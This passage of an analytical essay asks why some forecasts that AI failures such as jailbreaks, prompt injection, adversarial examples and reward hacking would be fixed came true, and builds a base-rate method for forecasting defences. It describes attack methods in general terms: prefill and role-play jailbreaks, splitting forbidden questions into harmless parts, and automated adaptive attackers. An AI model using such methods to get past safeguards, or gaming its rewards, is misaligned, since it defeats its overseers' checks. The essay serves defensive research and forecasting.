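Where a fix is made is only a rough guide to how long it will last. All five fixes were outside the network or replaced it with an older one, but they didn't last equally well. The filter against repeated tokens failed quickly. Training the network has also closed some exploits, including the "gift" attack on KataGo.

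A better guide is whether the fix removes something the attack needs. "SolidGoldMagikarp" caused trouble only as a single token, and a prefill attack needs a place to put the start of an answer. OpenAI's filter only blocked requests that looked like the known attack. The model was still just as easy to derail, so a slightly different request could get through. Anthropic's repair for the Fable 5 bypass also depends on recognising the attack. CaMeL, by contrast, does not let the model that reads an email use any tools.

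Developers can no longer write the start of Claude's answers on the newer models, even for harmless reasons such as making it use a particular format. Most jailbreaks can't practically be stopped by removing a feature. A role-play jailbreak, for example, needs only ordinary language, and a chatbot that didn't accept ordinary language would be useless.

A fix outside the network also protects only the places where someone has installed it. OpenAI's filter had this weakness if Azure did not use it, and so did Anthropic's fix, which removed a feature from new models but not from Haiku 4.5. A change to the network itself is included in every copy of that version of the model, although people who download an open-weight model can undo it.

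A post on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with the machine learning conference, also credits most practical gains in robustness to closed products with many components. It tells researchers there is little value in showing that a patched attack works again after a small change, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying flaw in place. This advice is sensible for choosing a research project, but it gives people less reason to retest old exploits. Often the only evidence that an exploit has stayed closed is that nobody has reported its return.

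## What separated the predictions that came true from the others

This table groups the main predictions by the type of claim they made. A "guarantee" is a claim about whether a whole kind of failure can or will end. The two predictions about harm are grouped separately because harm can stay low even when a failure is easy to cause.

| Kind of claim | Prediction | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
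|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit | A simple change might stop the passing trick against KataGo | November 2022 | True |
| One exploit | The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT is easy to patch, but others can use the same flaws | November 2023 | True on both counts |
| One exploit | OpenAI will fix the flattering GPT-4o update within days (Altman) | April 2025 | True for the update |
| One exploit | Anthropic will close the Fable 5 bypass (implied) | June 2026 | True |
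| Cost | Robustness is more tractable for language models than it had seemed (Hendrycks) | 2024 | Mostly true for the best-defended models |
| Cost | Layered defences will "eventually" contain prompt injection (Microsoft) | 2025 | Still open |
| Rate | Defensive distillation stops most attacks on image classifiers (implied) | November 2015 | False |
| Rate | Reward hacking will probably become more common as agents grow more complex | 2016 | Partly true |
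| Rate | Robust accuracy will reach 70.4% by June 2022 | 2021 | False, but true a year later |
| Rate | Synthetic data will be a key part of preventing prompt injection (Altman) | May 2023 | Largely true |
| Rate | Hallucination will be much better within two years, and people will stop discussing it (Altman) | June 2023 | Partly true |
| Rate | Hallucinations will be "largely eliminated by 2025" (Suleyman) | June 2023 | False |
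| Harm | Adversarial examples may have little practical impact | July 2017 | Partly true: so for cars, less so for chatbots |
| Harm | Prompt injection won't do much damage in 2025 | April 2025 | Probably true |
| Guarantee | Adversarial images "can be addressed in the short term" (OpenAI) | 2017 | False, if "addressed" meant fixed |
| Guarantee | New training will solve KataGo's ring weakness | July 2023 | Not true by May 2024, but no deadline |
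| Guarantee | Jailbreaks will be solved by the end of 2024 (Dalrymple) | June 2024 | False |
| Guarantee | Hallucination "isn't fixable" (Bender) | 2023 | Still open |
| Guarantee | Prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Still open |

All four claims about a single exploit came true, while none of the three optimistic guarantees has. The two pessimistic guarantees have no deadline, so they may never be settled.

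### Narrow claims and broad ones

Narrow predictions are more likely to come true, partly as a matter of logic. Ending all jailbreaks would also end the Fable 5 bypass, so the broader outcome cannot be more likely. But people have sometimes ended a whole kind of failure when they could state exactly what to rule out. Potential-based rewards stop a boat from earning points by going in circles, and parameterised queries stop SQL injection wherever programmers use them correctly.

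Breadth also can't explain why Altman did better than Suleyman, because both forecasts covered hallucination as a whole. Suleyman promised a much larger improvement.

### Someone looking for the next failure

Another possible explanation is that failures last when the search for new ones continues. Attackers look for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and training uncovers reward hacks. Nobody needs to search for altered road signs that fool cars, because putting a bag over the sign also works. The harm from altered signs has stayed low.

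Hallucination and reward hacking fit this pattern less well. Hallucination has no attacker, but it hasn't gone away, perhaps because training rewards lucky guesses. Reward hacking has become much rarer in some companies' models, even though training searches for ways to cheat. Developers run that search themselves, so they can read the cheats it finds and change the scoring, whereas a real attacker won't show them failed attempts.

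Email spam is an older case with opponents who adapt. In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," CBS News' *Gates* reported. He described three methods. One would make senders complete a puzzle that only a person could solve, and another would make their computers do a calculation that would take too much time to repeat for millions of messages. The third, which he expected to dominate, would let people charge strangers for unwanted email.

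Microsoft soon began to soften the promise. A spokesman told Datamation that spam would fall to "a very manageable level". A year later, according to Salon's *How Microsoft is losing the war on spam* (2005), the company aimed to help "contain" spam, which still made up over 60% of email. When the two years were up, the manager of Microsoft's anti-spam programs argued that solving spam didn't require eliminating it, according to a Seattle newspaper quoted in Slashdot's *Has Microsoft 'Solved' Spam?* (2006). By that standard, Gates had been right about people who used good filters. In CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, an executive at an email security firm said the prediction had not come true.

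Spammers had meanwhile found new ways to get past filters, such as showing a message's text as a picture, which people could read but filters couldn't. EDUCAUSE's *Spam Doubles, Finding New Ways to Deliver Itself* cites a filtering company's count in which spam doubled in a year to over 90% of email. Much of the increase came from these picture messages.

Spam still made up 45% of email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026), but most of it no longer reaches anyone. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures applied to someone sent 100 emails a day, 45 would be spam, and at most one of these would get through about every three weeks. Gates was therefore wrong about spam as a whole but eventually about right for many inboxes. This was largely because of filters, which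 were not among the three methods.

Prompt injection could follow the same course, and Microsoft's prediction of an eventual fix would then come true. But a single successful injection might empty a bank account, while a stray advertisement does almost no harm.

### Can anyone check the result?

Failures might also last longer when people can't measure whether a fix has worked. Rando and colleagues make this point as part of their argument that language models are harder to secure than earlier image classifiers. Researchers attacking classifiers had an agreed limit on how far they could change each pixel, and an attack clearly succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. An attacker can send a language model any text, and in some research can also retrain the model. People also disagree about which answers are harmful.

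Rando and colleagues think this makes the problem harder to solve as well as to define. An attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but can't adjust a word that way, so automated searches work less well on text and people often find the best attacks. This also hurts defenders, who can't train a model against the worst attacks if no program can find them.

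The third difficulty is measuring whether a defence works. Researchers often have a language model judge whether an attack succeeded, and a defence that uses a similar model as a filter can score almost perfectly while missing every attack that the judge misses. Results can also differ by measurement method, even when each method is applied honestly. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged that prompt injections had compromised 19.6% of runs, while a simpler automatic rule gave 15.4%. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems.

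The argument explains why progress is hard to measure, but not why some predictions came true and others didn't. Every game of Go has a clear result, and robust accuracy has a precise definition, yet neither KataGo's ring weakness nor adversarial images had a full fix when last tested. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that success is often clearer for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because a tester can check, for example, whether an agent sent an email, but prompt injection has no full fix either. OpenAI, by contrast, removed the flattering update within days, although its launch checks had no test for flattery.

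Precise measurement seems to matter more for how soon people discover that a prediction has failed than for whether it comes true. Carlini and Wagner refuted defensive distillation within eight months. People can still argue about Suleyman's forecast because its 20% definition is disputed.

Rando and colleagues also respond to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images because a model only has to avoid certain answers. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but write that security against the worst ones has "barely improved". This now looks too strong for the best-defended models, which experts seem to need weeks to break, though it still fits open-weight models. Their title, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", is stronger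 than their text, where they warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

### Fixes that remove what a failure needs

For the exploits that were closed, whether a fix removed something the attack needed was a better guide to the outcome than whether the fix was outside the network. Memory-safety bugs are a larger test of this idea, because programmers have tried several kinds of fix for them over decades. Such a bug lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and an attacker may be able to use it to take control of the computer. Programmers who use the languages C and C++ largely have to avoid these bugs themselves. In 1988 the Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet.

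Google (2024) divides the software industry's response into four stages. In the first three, companies patched bugs after people found them, added protections that made the remaining bugs harder to exploit, and built tools to hunt for bugs. In the terms used for AI failures, these were exploit fixes and mitigations. They helped, but Google judged them inadequate and increasingly expensive. For instance, Google (2024) reported a month later that one protection in Chrome dealt with 57% of one type of memory bug in the browser's most privileged processes.

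The fourth stage is to write new code in languages such as Rust, whose rules prevent most of these bugs. Android's developers made this a priority from about 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Old code becomes safer by itself, because people gradually find and fix its bugs. In Google's model, the number of bugs that remain after t years is

$$N(t)=N_0\,e^{-t/\lambda},$$

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the average lifetime of a bug. If that lifetime is 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer bugs than new code. So once developers stop adding new memory bugs, the total falls quickly even if nobody rewrites anything.

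Memory-safety bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Their share fell below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google reports that the number of these bugs has fallen too, so their share didn't shrink only because other kinds of bugs increased.

Vander Stoep counts one memory-safety vulnerability, which the team caught before release, in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One bug is too few to measure a rate, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the Rust code contained 100 such bugs, it would have about one-fiftieth as many per line as the C and C++ code.

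Rust prevents many memory bugs because its compiler can check a precise rule before the program runs. Two fixes for language models, CaMeL and the removal of Claude's prefill feature, work by taking away something the attack needs. Nobody yet knows how to build a similar safeguard into the model itself, so that it can understand an instruction in an email but never obey it.

### What developers are willing to give up

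Developers can make many failures rarer by giving up some usefulness, as Anthropic does when it blocks some harmless biology questions, but this doesn't always stop attackers. KataGo's nine rounds of defensive training and the prompt injection filter PIGuard both greatly reduced ordinary performance, and attackers still beat them. The sacrifice seems to help most when developers give up something the attack depends on. Sometimes no sacrifice is needed, as when Android's developers began writing code in Rust. They spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

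### Money and effort

Effort explains the differences between companies better than it explains which kinds of failure get fixed. It probably accounts for much of the gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in FAR AI's jailbreak tests. But although researchers have written over nine thousand papers on adversarial examples, the record for robust accuracy on small photographs has stalled at a little over 70 percent.

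A rich company may also have reasons not to try very hard to fix a problem. In 2005, by one estimate Salon cited, over 60% of spam came from hijacked home computers, and experts blamed security holes in Windows. But Microsoft withheld a major security update from people with pirated copies. Critics said it also wanted to protect its own marketing emails.

Effort can also go into the wrong work. Zorz describes an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 successful prompt injections and another found 4,282. Researchers trained a copy of a small model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy in 11 (27.5%). The gap could be due to chance, though the copy trained on the larger collection also did worse in two of the three other comparisons.

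The researchers suspect that the attacking tools kept rewording a few tricks, so they built a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded against the trained agent on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. The trained agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (65% vs. 62%). This mitigation is promising, and the gain came from varying the attacks and teaching the agent to check its actions, not from using a larger collection of attacks.

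### Do more capable models fix their own weaknesses?

People have often expected failures to disappear as models improve. They have tended to be right about failures of ability, and even too cautious. In 2021, forecasters predicted what AI systems would score on competition mathematics in 2025, and the systems passed that score two years early.

Robustness has followed ability much less closely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called it "orthogonal to performance" because tiny changes could defeat systems that outperformed people at a task. KataGo fits this description, but "orthogonal" is too strong for language models. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, more capable models resisted jailbreaks better, at least when the attacker stayed the same.

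The results for prompt injection are mixed. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. But they compromised GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model, in only 8.4%. A weak model may sometimes look robust because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions.

The difference between ability and robustness may come from what training rewards. A mistake in algebra lowers a model's score, so ordinary training makes such mistakes less common. Successful reward hacks and lucky guesses raise the score. KataGo's practice games hardly ever contained a large ring of stones, so its mistakes about rings were rarely penalised. If so, greater ability fixes the weaknesses that training already penalises, and developers have to add a penalty for the others.

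Greater ability can also make a remaining weakness more dangerous, because more capable models keep more of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. Jailbreaking reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

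Capable models may help more by finding weaknesses for people to fix. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two releases of Chrome, prepared with AI's help, fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. One bug that AI found earlier that year had been in the code for over 13 years. Engineers can fix such a bug by editing Chrome's code, but nobody can edit a language model with the same precision. Even for Chrome, which is still mostly written in C++, Google calls memory-safe languages the long-term solution.

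### Too few cases to separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, so these cases can't show how much each one matters. The four exploit claims in the table were narrow, and all four fixes left the network alone or replaced it with an older one, so either fact could explain their success. Two other examples help separate the explanations, but they aren't enough to settle the matter. The gift attack on KataGo was a narrow problem that training solved, and CaMeL is an outside fix that comes close to stopping a broad class of hijacked actions.

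The search for explanations also began after most of the outcomes were known, which makes a good fit less impressive. Take the four exploit claims that came true and the three optimistic guarantees that didn't. A feature that had nothing to do with success, but happened to apply to four of the seven, would have a 1-in-35 chance of picking out exactly the four successes. With six unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is

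$$1-\left(\frac{34}{35}\right)^6\approx 16\%.$$

The true risk of a false pattern could be higher, because choosing different predictions for the table could also change how well the explanations fit. One of the nine cases consists of exploits that developers closed, so the table is bound to make narrow promises look good. Spam and memory safety are also famous examples, and the explanations might fit less famous computing problems less well.

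## How to estimate the chance that a failure will be fixed by a date

A forecaster can estimate the chance that the next prediction will come true without knowing exactly why earlier ones failed. To do this, the forecaster writes down what would count as a fix, finds out how often similar claims have come true, and adjusts for whatever is different this time. Suppose that in January 2027 a company adds a new control to its email agent and announces that prompt injection will "soon" be fixed.

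### Turning "soon" into a question

The question needs an unambiguous date. The title of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* originally included "by 2025", which became "by the end of 2025" in July 2024. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the answer could have depended on that change. For the email agent, the date can be 31 December 2027.

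The question also needs a threshold on a named test. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach*, a page about its own benchmark, that no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a question tied to any other benchmark would count that model as fixed. The threshold should also include how useful the agent must remain.

The prediction should also specify what the attacker is allowed to do, including how many attempts they get. In the July 2026 figures that Schneier discussed, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt against Claude Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time within 15, so the model would meet a 1% limit for one attempt but not for 15. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives a good example of a claim that specifies the attacker: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to the network and may change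 each colour value by up to about 8 of its 255 steps.

Finally, someone has to judge the result, preferably someone with no stake in it. In *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, two of the listed experts had bet on yes. The judge also needs a rule for what happens if nobody tests the agent, because otherwise an untested defence could pass.

Here are three questions that a journalist could reasonably report under the headline "Prompt injection fixed":

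| Wording, for 31 December 2027 | Reasonable probability |
|---|---|
| On a named benchmark, fewer than 1% of injections succeed on the first try | 90% |
| Outside testers who know how the control works get 800 tries at each of 100 scenarios and hijack the agent in fewer than five, while it completes at least 90% as many ordinary tasks as it would without the control | 20% |
| Researchers have tried to hijack the agent, and nobody has published an injection that works | 2% |

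The 90% estimate is based on the assumption that the company uses one of the most robust models. Opus 5 would already have met that condition in July, and so would its predecessor, which had a rate of 0.5%. The 2% estimate is low because a single success by anyone is enough to resolve the question as no, as in the Carlini question about open-weight models. The 20% estimate is harder to derive.

### A base rate from 44 defences

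Four studies tested published defences with adaptive attacks. Three were named earlier, and the fourth is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). "Broken" means something somewhat different in each study.

| Study | Tested | Broken | What "broken" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Attackers could evade every detector, though five made this slightly harder or helped on simple images |
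| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018 | 9 | 7 | Six failed completely and one partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Accuracy fell well below the original claim, in most cases to that of a baseline network |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | 12 | 12 | Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most, and 71% against the most resistant |

In total, attackers broke 42 of 44 defenses. The other two both used adversarial training, and the modest claims made for them held up, but neither was a fix. One network classified 47% of attacked images correctly. The other classified 15% correctly, against changes to the images that were half as large.

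A simple way to turn such a record into a forecast is Laplace's rule. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Laplace's rule assumes that, before any trials, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. With two survivors among 44 defences, it gives the next one a 3/46 chance of surviving, or about 6.5%, which is close to the 4.5% from plain division. The rule matters more when there have been no successes. None of the twelve language-model defences survived, so plain division gives 0%, while Laplace's rule gives 1/14, or about 7%.

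If the 44 results were independent, there would be a 90% chance that the true survival rate lay between about 2% and 13%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study, in which attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested. Adding those eight would lower the estimate only to 5.6%.

### Why 6.5% may be too low or too high

Researchers who want to publish a successful attack might choose weak targets, which would make the estimate too low, but there is some evidence against this. Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from the first seven papers published on the subject. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and didn't drop any after seeing the results.

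But two of the studies left out defences that looked especially hard to break. The 2018 study excluded two that came with mathematical proofs, and a third that was claimed to resist only attackers without access to the network. The 2025 study excluded CaMeL. If all four had been included and survived, the record would be six survivors out of 48, and Laplace's rule would give 14%.

Publication may also distort the count. Carlini and colleagues point out that academics don't usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to report breaking many at once. A team that failed to break most of the defences it tried might have had less to publish. Carlini also co-wrote all four studies, so the results partly reflect one unusually skilled attacker's methods and choice of targets. If the 44 results contained only as much information as 11 independent ones with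 the same survival rate, Laplace's rule would give about 12%.

A broken defence may still be useful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls filters a "useful—but limited" component because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Its attackers had a lot of computing power, since the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used a different adaptive attacker, which succeeded at most 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, compared with 71% to 96% in the 2025 study. The newer tests used small models and only 40 scenarios for each, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a defence could miss the threshold in one forecasting question and still meet a less strict one in another.

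The 6.5% estimate may also be too high, because it counts the two adversarially trained networks as successes even though they got more than half of the attacked images wrong. If only a real fix counts, there were no successes in 44 trials, and the estimate falls to 2.2%.

Most defences have never faced a serious outside attack, either. Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that seemed to concern defences for image classifiers, far more than the thirty or so defences known to have failed. That doesn't mean the others work. Many of the defences in the four studies had passed review at a leading conference, so a typical untested one may well be weaker. (Dozens are variants of adversarial training, which would probably live up to modest claims.)

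The 6.5% also applies to only one particular defence. If 20 new defences each had an independent 6.5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one would survive would be 74%. That figure is unreliable because similar defences tend to fail for the same reason. Announcements often confuse the claim that a particular product will be secure with the very different claim that somebody will find a secure design.

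### Adjusting for the email agent

The company's control sits outside the model. None of the 12 language-model defences in the 2025 study did so in the way that CaMeL does. There is some early evidence that putting controls outside the model helps. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules before they take effect. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, at 2.6%. But they tested only one small model with one handwritten attack template, and they warn that researchers have tested most such systems mainly on attacks fixed in advance.

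*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences by putting three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and having an automated attacker try to extract them. Each defence that relied on the model alone failed within 300 rounds. A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted leaks by searching answers for the same text. If the model had spelled a secret backwards, the answer would probably have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Most of the team also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

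A forecaster can combine evidence like this by working with odds. A probability of 6.5% is odds of 3 to 43, or about 0.07. The forecaster multiplies these odds by a factor for each relevant feature, then converts the result back to a probability. The factors below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Feature | Multiply odds by | Plausible range | Effect on 6.5%, taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
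| The control is outside the model | 4 | 1.5 to 10 | 22% (9–41%) |
| A computer can check exactly whether an action is allowed | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 9% (7–17%) |
| The company has a large budget | 1.25 | 1 to 2 | 8% (7–12%) |
| The agent must remain nearly as useful | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 3% (2–7%) |

The factor for an exact check is small because it overlaps with the factor above it, for controls outside the model. Those controls work largely because ordinary software can check a rule, so a larger factor here would count the same advantage twice.

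Spending on a problem raises the estimate by only a small factor because it seems to reduce the rate of successful attacks more reliably than it ends a type of attack. In the figures Schneier discussed, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against the most robust model from any company other than Anthropic, and 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5. Extra effort probably explains part of that gap, but even Opus 5 isn't immune.

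The last factor is below 1 because strict controls often stop an agent from doing its job. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. That is 92% as many, so CaMeL would barely meet the condition in the example. It did far worse in some other tests.

Multiplying the four factors gives 3.75, which raises the odds to 0.26 and the probability to about 21%, rounded to 20% in the first table. The probability would be 3% with every factor at the bottom of its range and 81% with every factor at the top. Neither extreme is likely, but 20% here means only "probably not", and an estimate of 10% or 35% would be hard to prove wrong.

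### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score to check their probabilities against what happened. For one question it is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

where p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters had assessed Dalrymple's prediction that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of 2024, and one gave it an 80% chance and the other 10%. The prediction failed, so the first would score 0.8² = 0.64 and the second 0.1² = 0.01. If it had come true, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.81.

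You can't tell who is the better forecaster from one question, since even events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Suppose the true chance on every question is 20%, and one person always says 20% while another always says 10%. The first will have a better average score in the long run, but only by 0.01. It would take about 250 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. There have been far fewer dated public predictions that an AI failure would be fixed, so nobody has a long enough track record on this subject to tell apart two forecasters who both give reasonable, low estimates. You can still use the score to identify someone who keeps saying 80% about things that don't happen.

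### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from the platform Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus's combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance, with an average log score of 0.70. Spreading probability evenly over the whole range of answers would score zero, and the average for all such questions on the site was 2.17.

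The forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Shorter deadlines didn't make the forecasts more accurate, and neither did a larger crowd, though every question had at least 25 forecasters. Prieto doubts that some of the questions are very informative about AI. For example, the questions about computing power partly concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

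Later forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too high for one coding test (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They were less accurate on effects outside the laboratory, putting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Most of the participants expected very rapid AI progress, so their accuracy may not be typical of forecasters in general.

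No question in that survey was about whether a defence would survive an adaptive attack. The closest evidence is Hypermind's forecasts of robust accuracy, which were too high at first, unlike its mathematics forecasts. Forecasters who have learned to raise their estimates of AI progress shouldn't automatically do the same for defences.

### "Never" is also a forecast

Someone who says that a failure will never be fixed is assigning zero probability to a fix by any future date, which is a much stronger claim than saying that it won't be fixed next year. If the chance of a fix were a steady 3% a year, the failure would most likely go unfixed in any given year, but the chance of a fix would be 26% within ten years and 60% within thirty.

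Since 2021, confident claims about what AI can't do have tended to prove wrong. When the mathematical olympiad market rose to 85%, one trader called it "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago". Security researchers have made this mistake too. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and would always need careful manual tuning. Five years later, some of them co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which automated attackers broke most of the defences, although human testers still did better.

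A proof can justify a forecast of "never", but only for the exact claim it covers, as with the theorem about hallucination. Prompt injection has a long record of failed defences, but no proof covers every possible design. Laplace's rule is useful here because it never gives a probability of zero, however long the run of failures.

### When attackers use AI too

AI systems now do research for both defenders and attackers, so fixes might arrive sooner than the past record suggests, but new attacks might too. In early 2025, the best agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke only 21% of real image defences. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that wrote new attack algorithms for language models, using a library of existing attacks and a program that scored each attempt. The new algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods, and some developed on unrelated models also worked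 against a version of MetaSecAlign. The algorithms need access to a model's internal numbers, which attackers don't have for most commercial products.

Attack research is particularly easy to automate because a computer can immediately check whether an attack worked, and an agent can then try again. A defender has to show that no attack works, which usually can't be checked this way.

AI helps defenders more, relative to attackers, when software can check the defence. It can help engineers find and repair bugs in an ordinary program, or prove that a control outside the model never allows a forbidden action. For the email agent, this might justify raising the estimate from 20% to 25%. For a defence that depends on the model's own judgement, there is little reason to move far from 6.5%. In both cases, AI should shorten the wait to find out whether a defence works, since a weak one is likely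 to fail sooner. A defence that survives a year of automated attacks in 2027 will deserve more confidence than one that survived a year of occasional attacks by graduate students in 2017.
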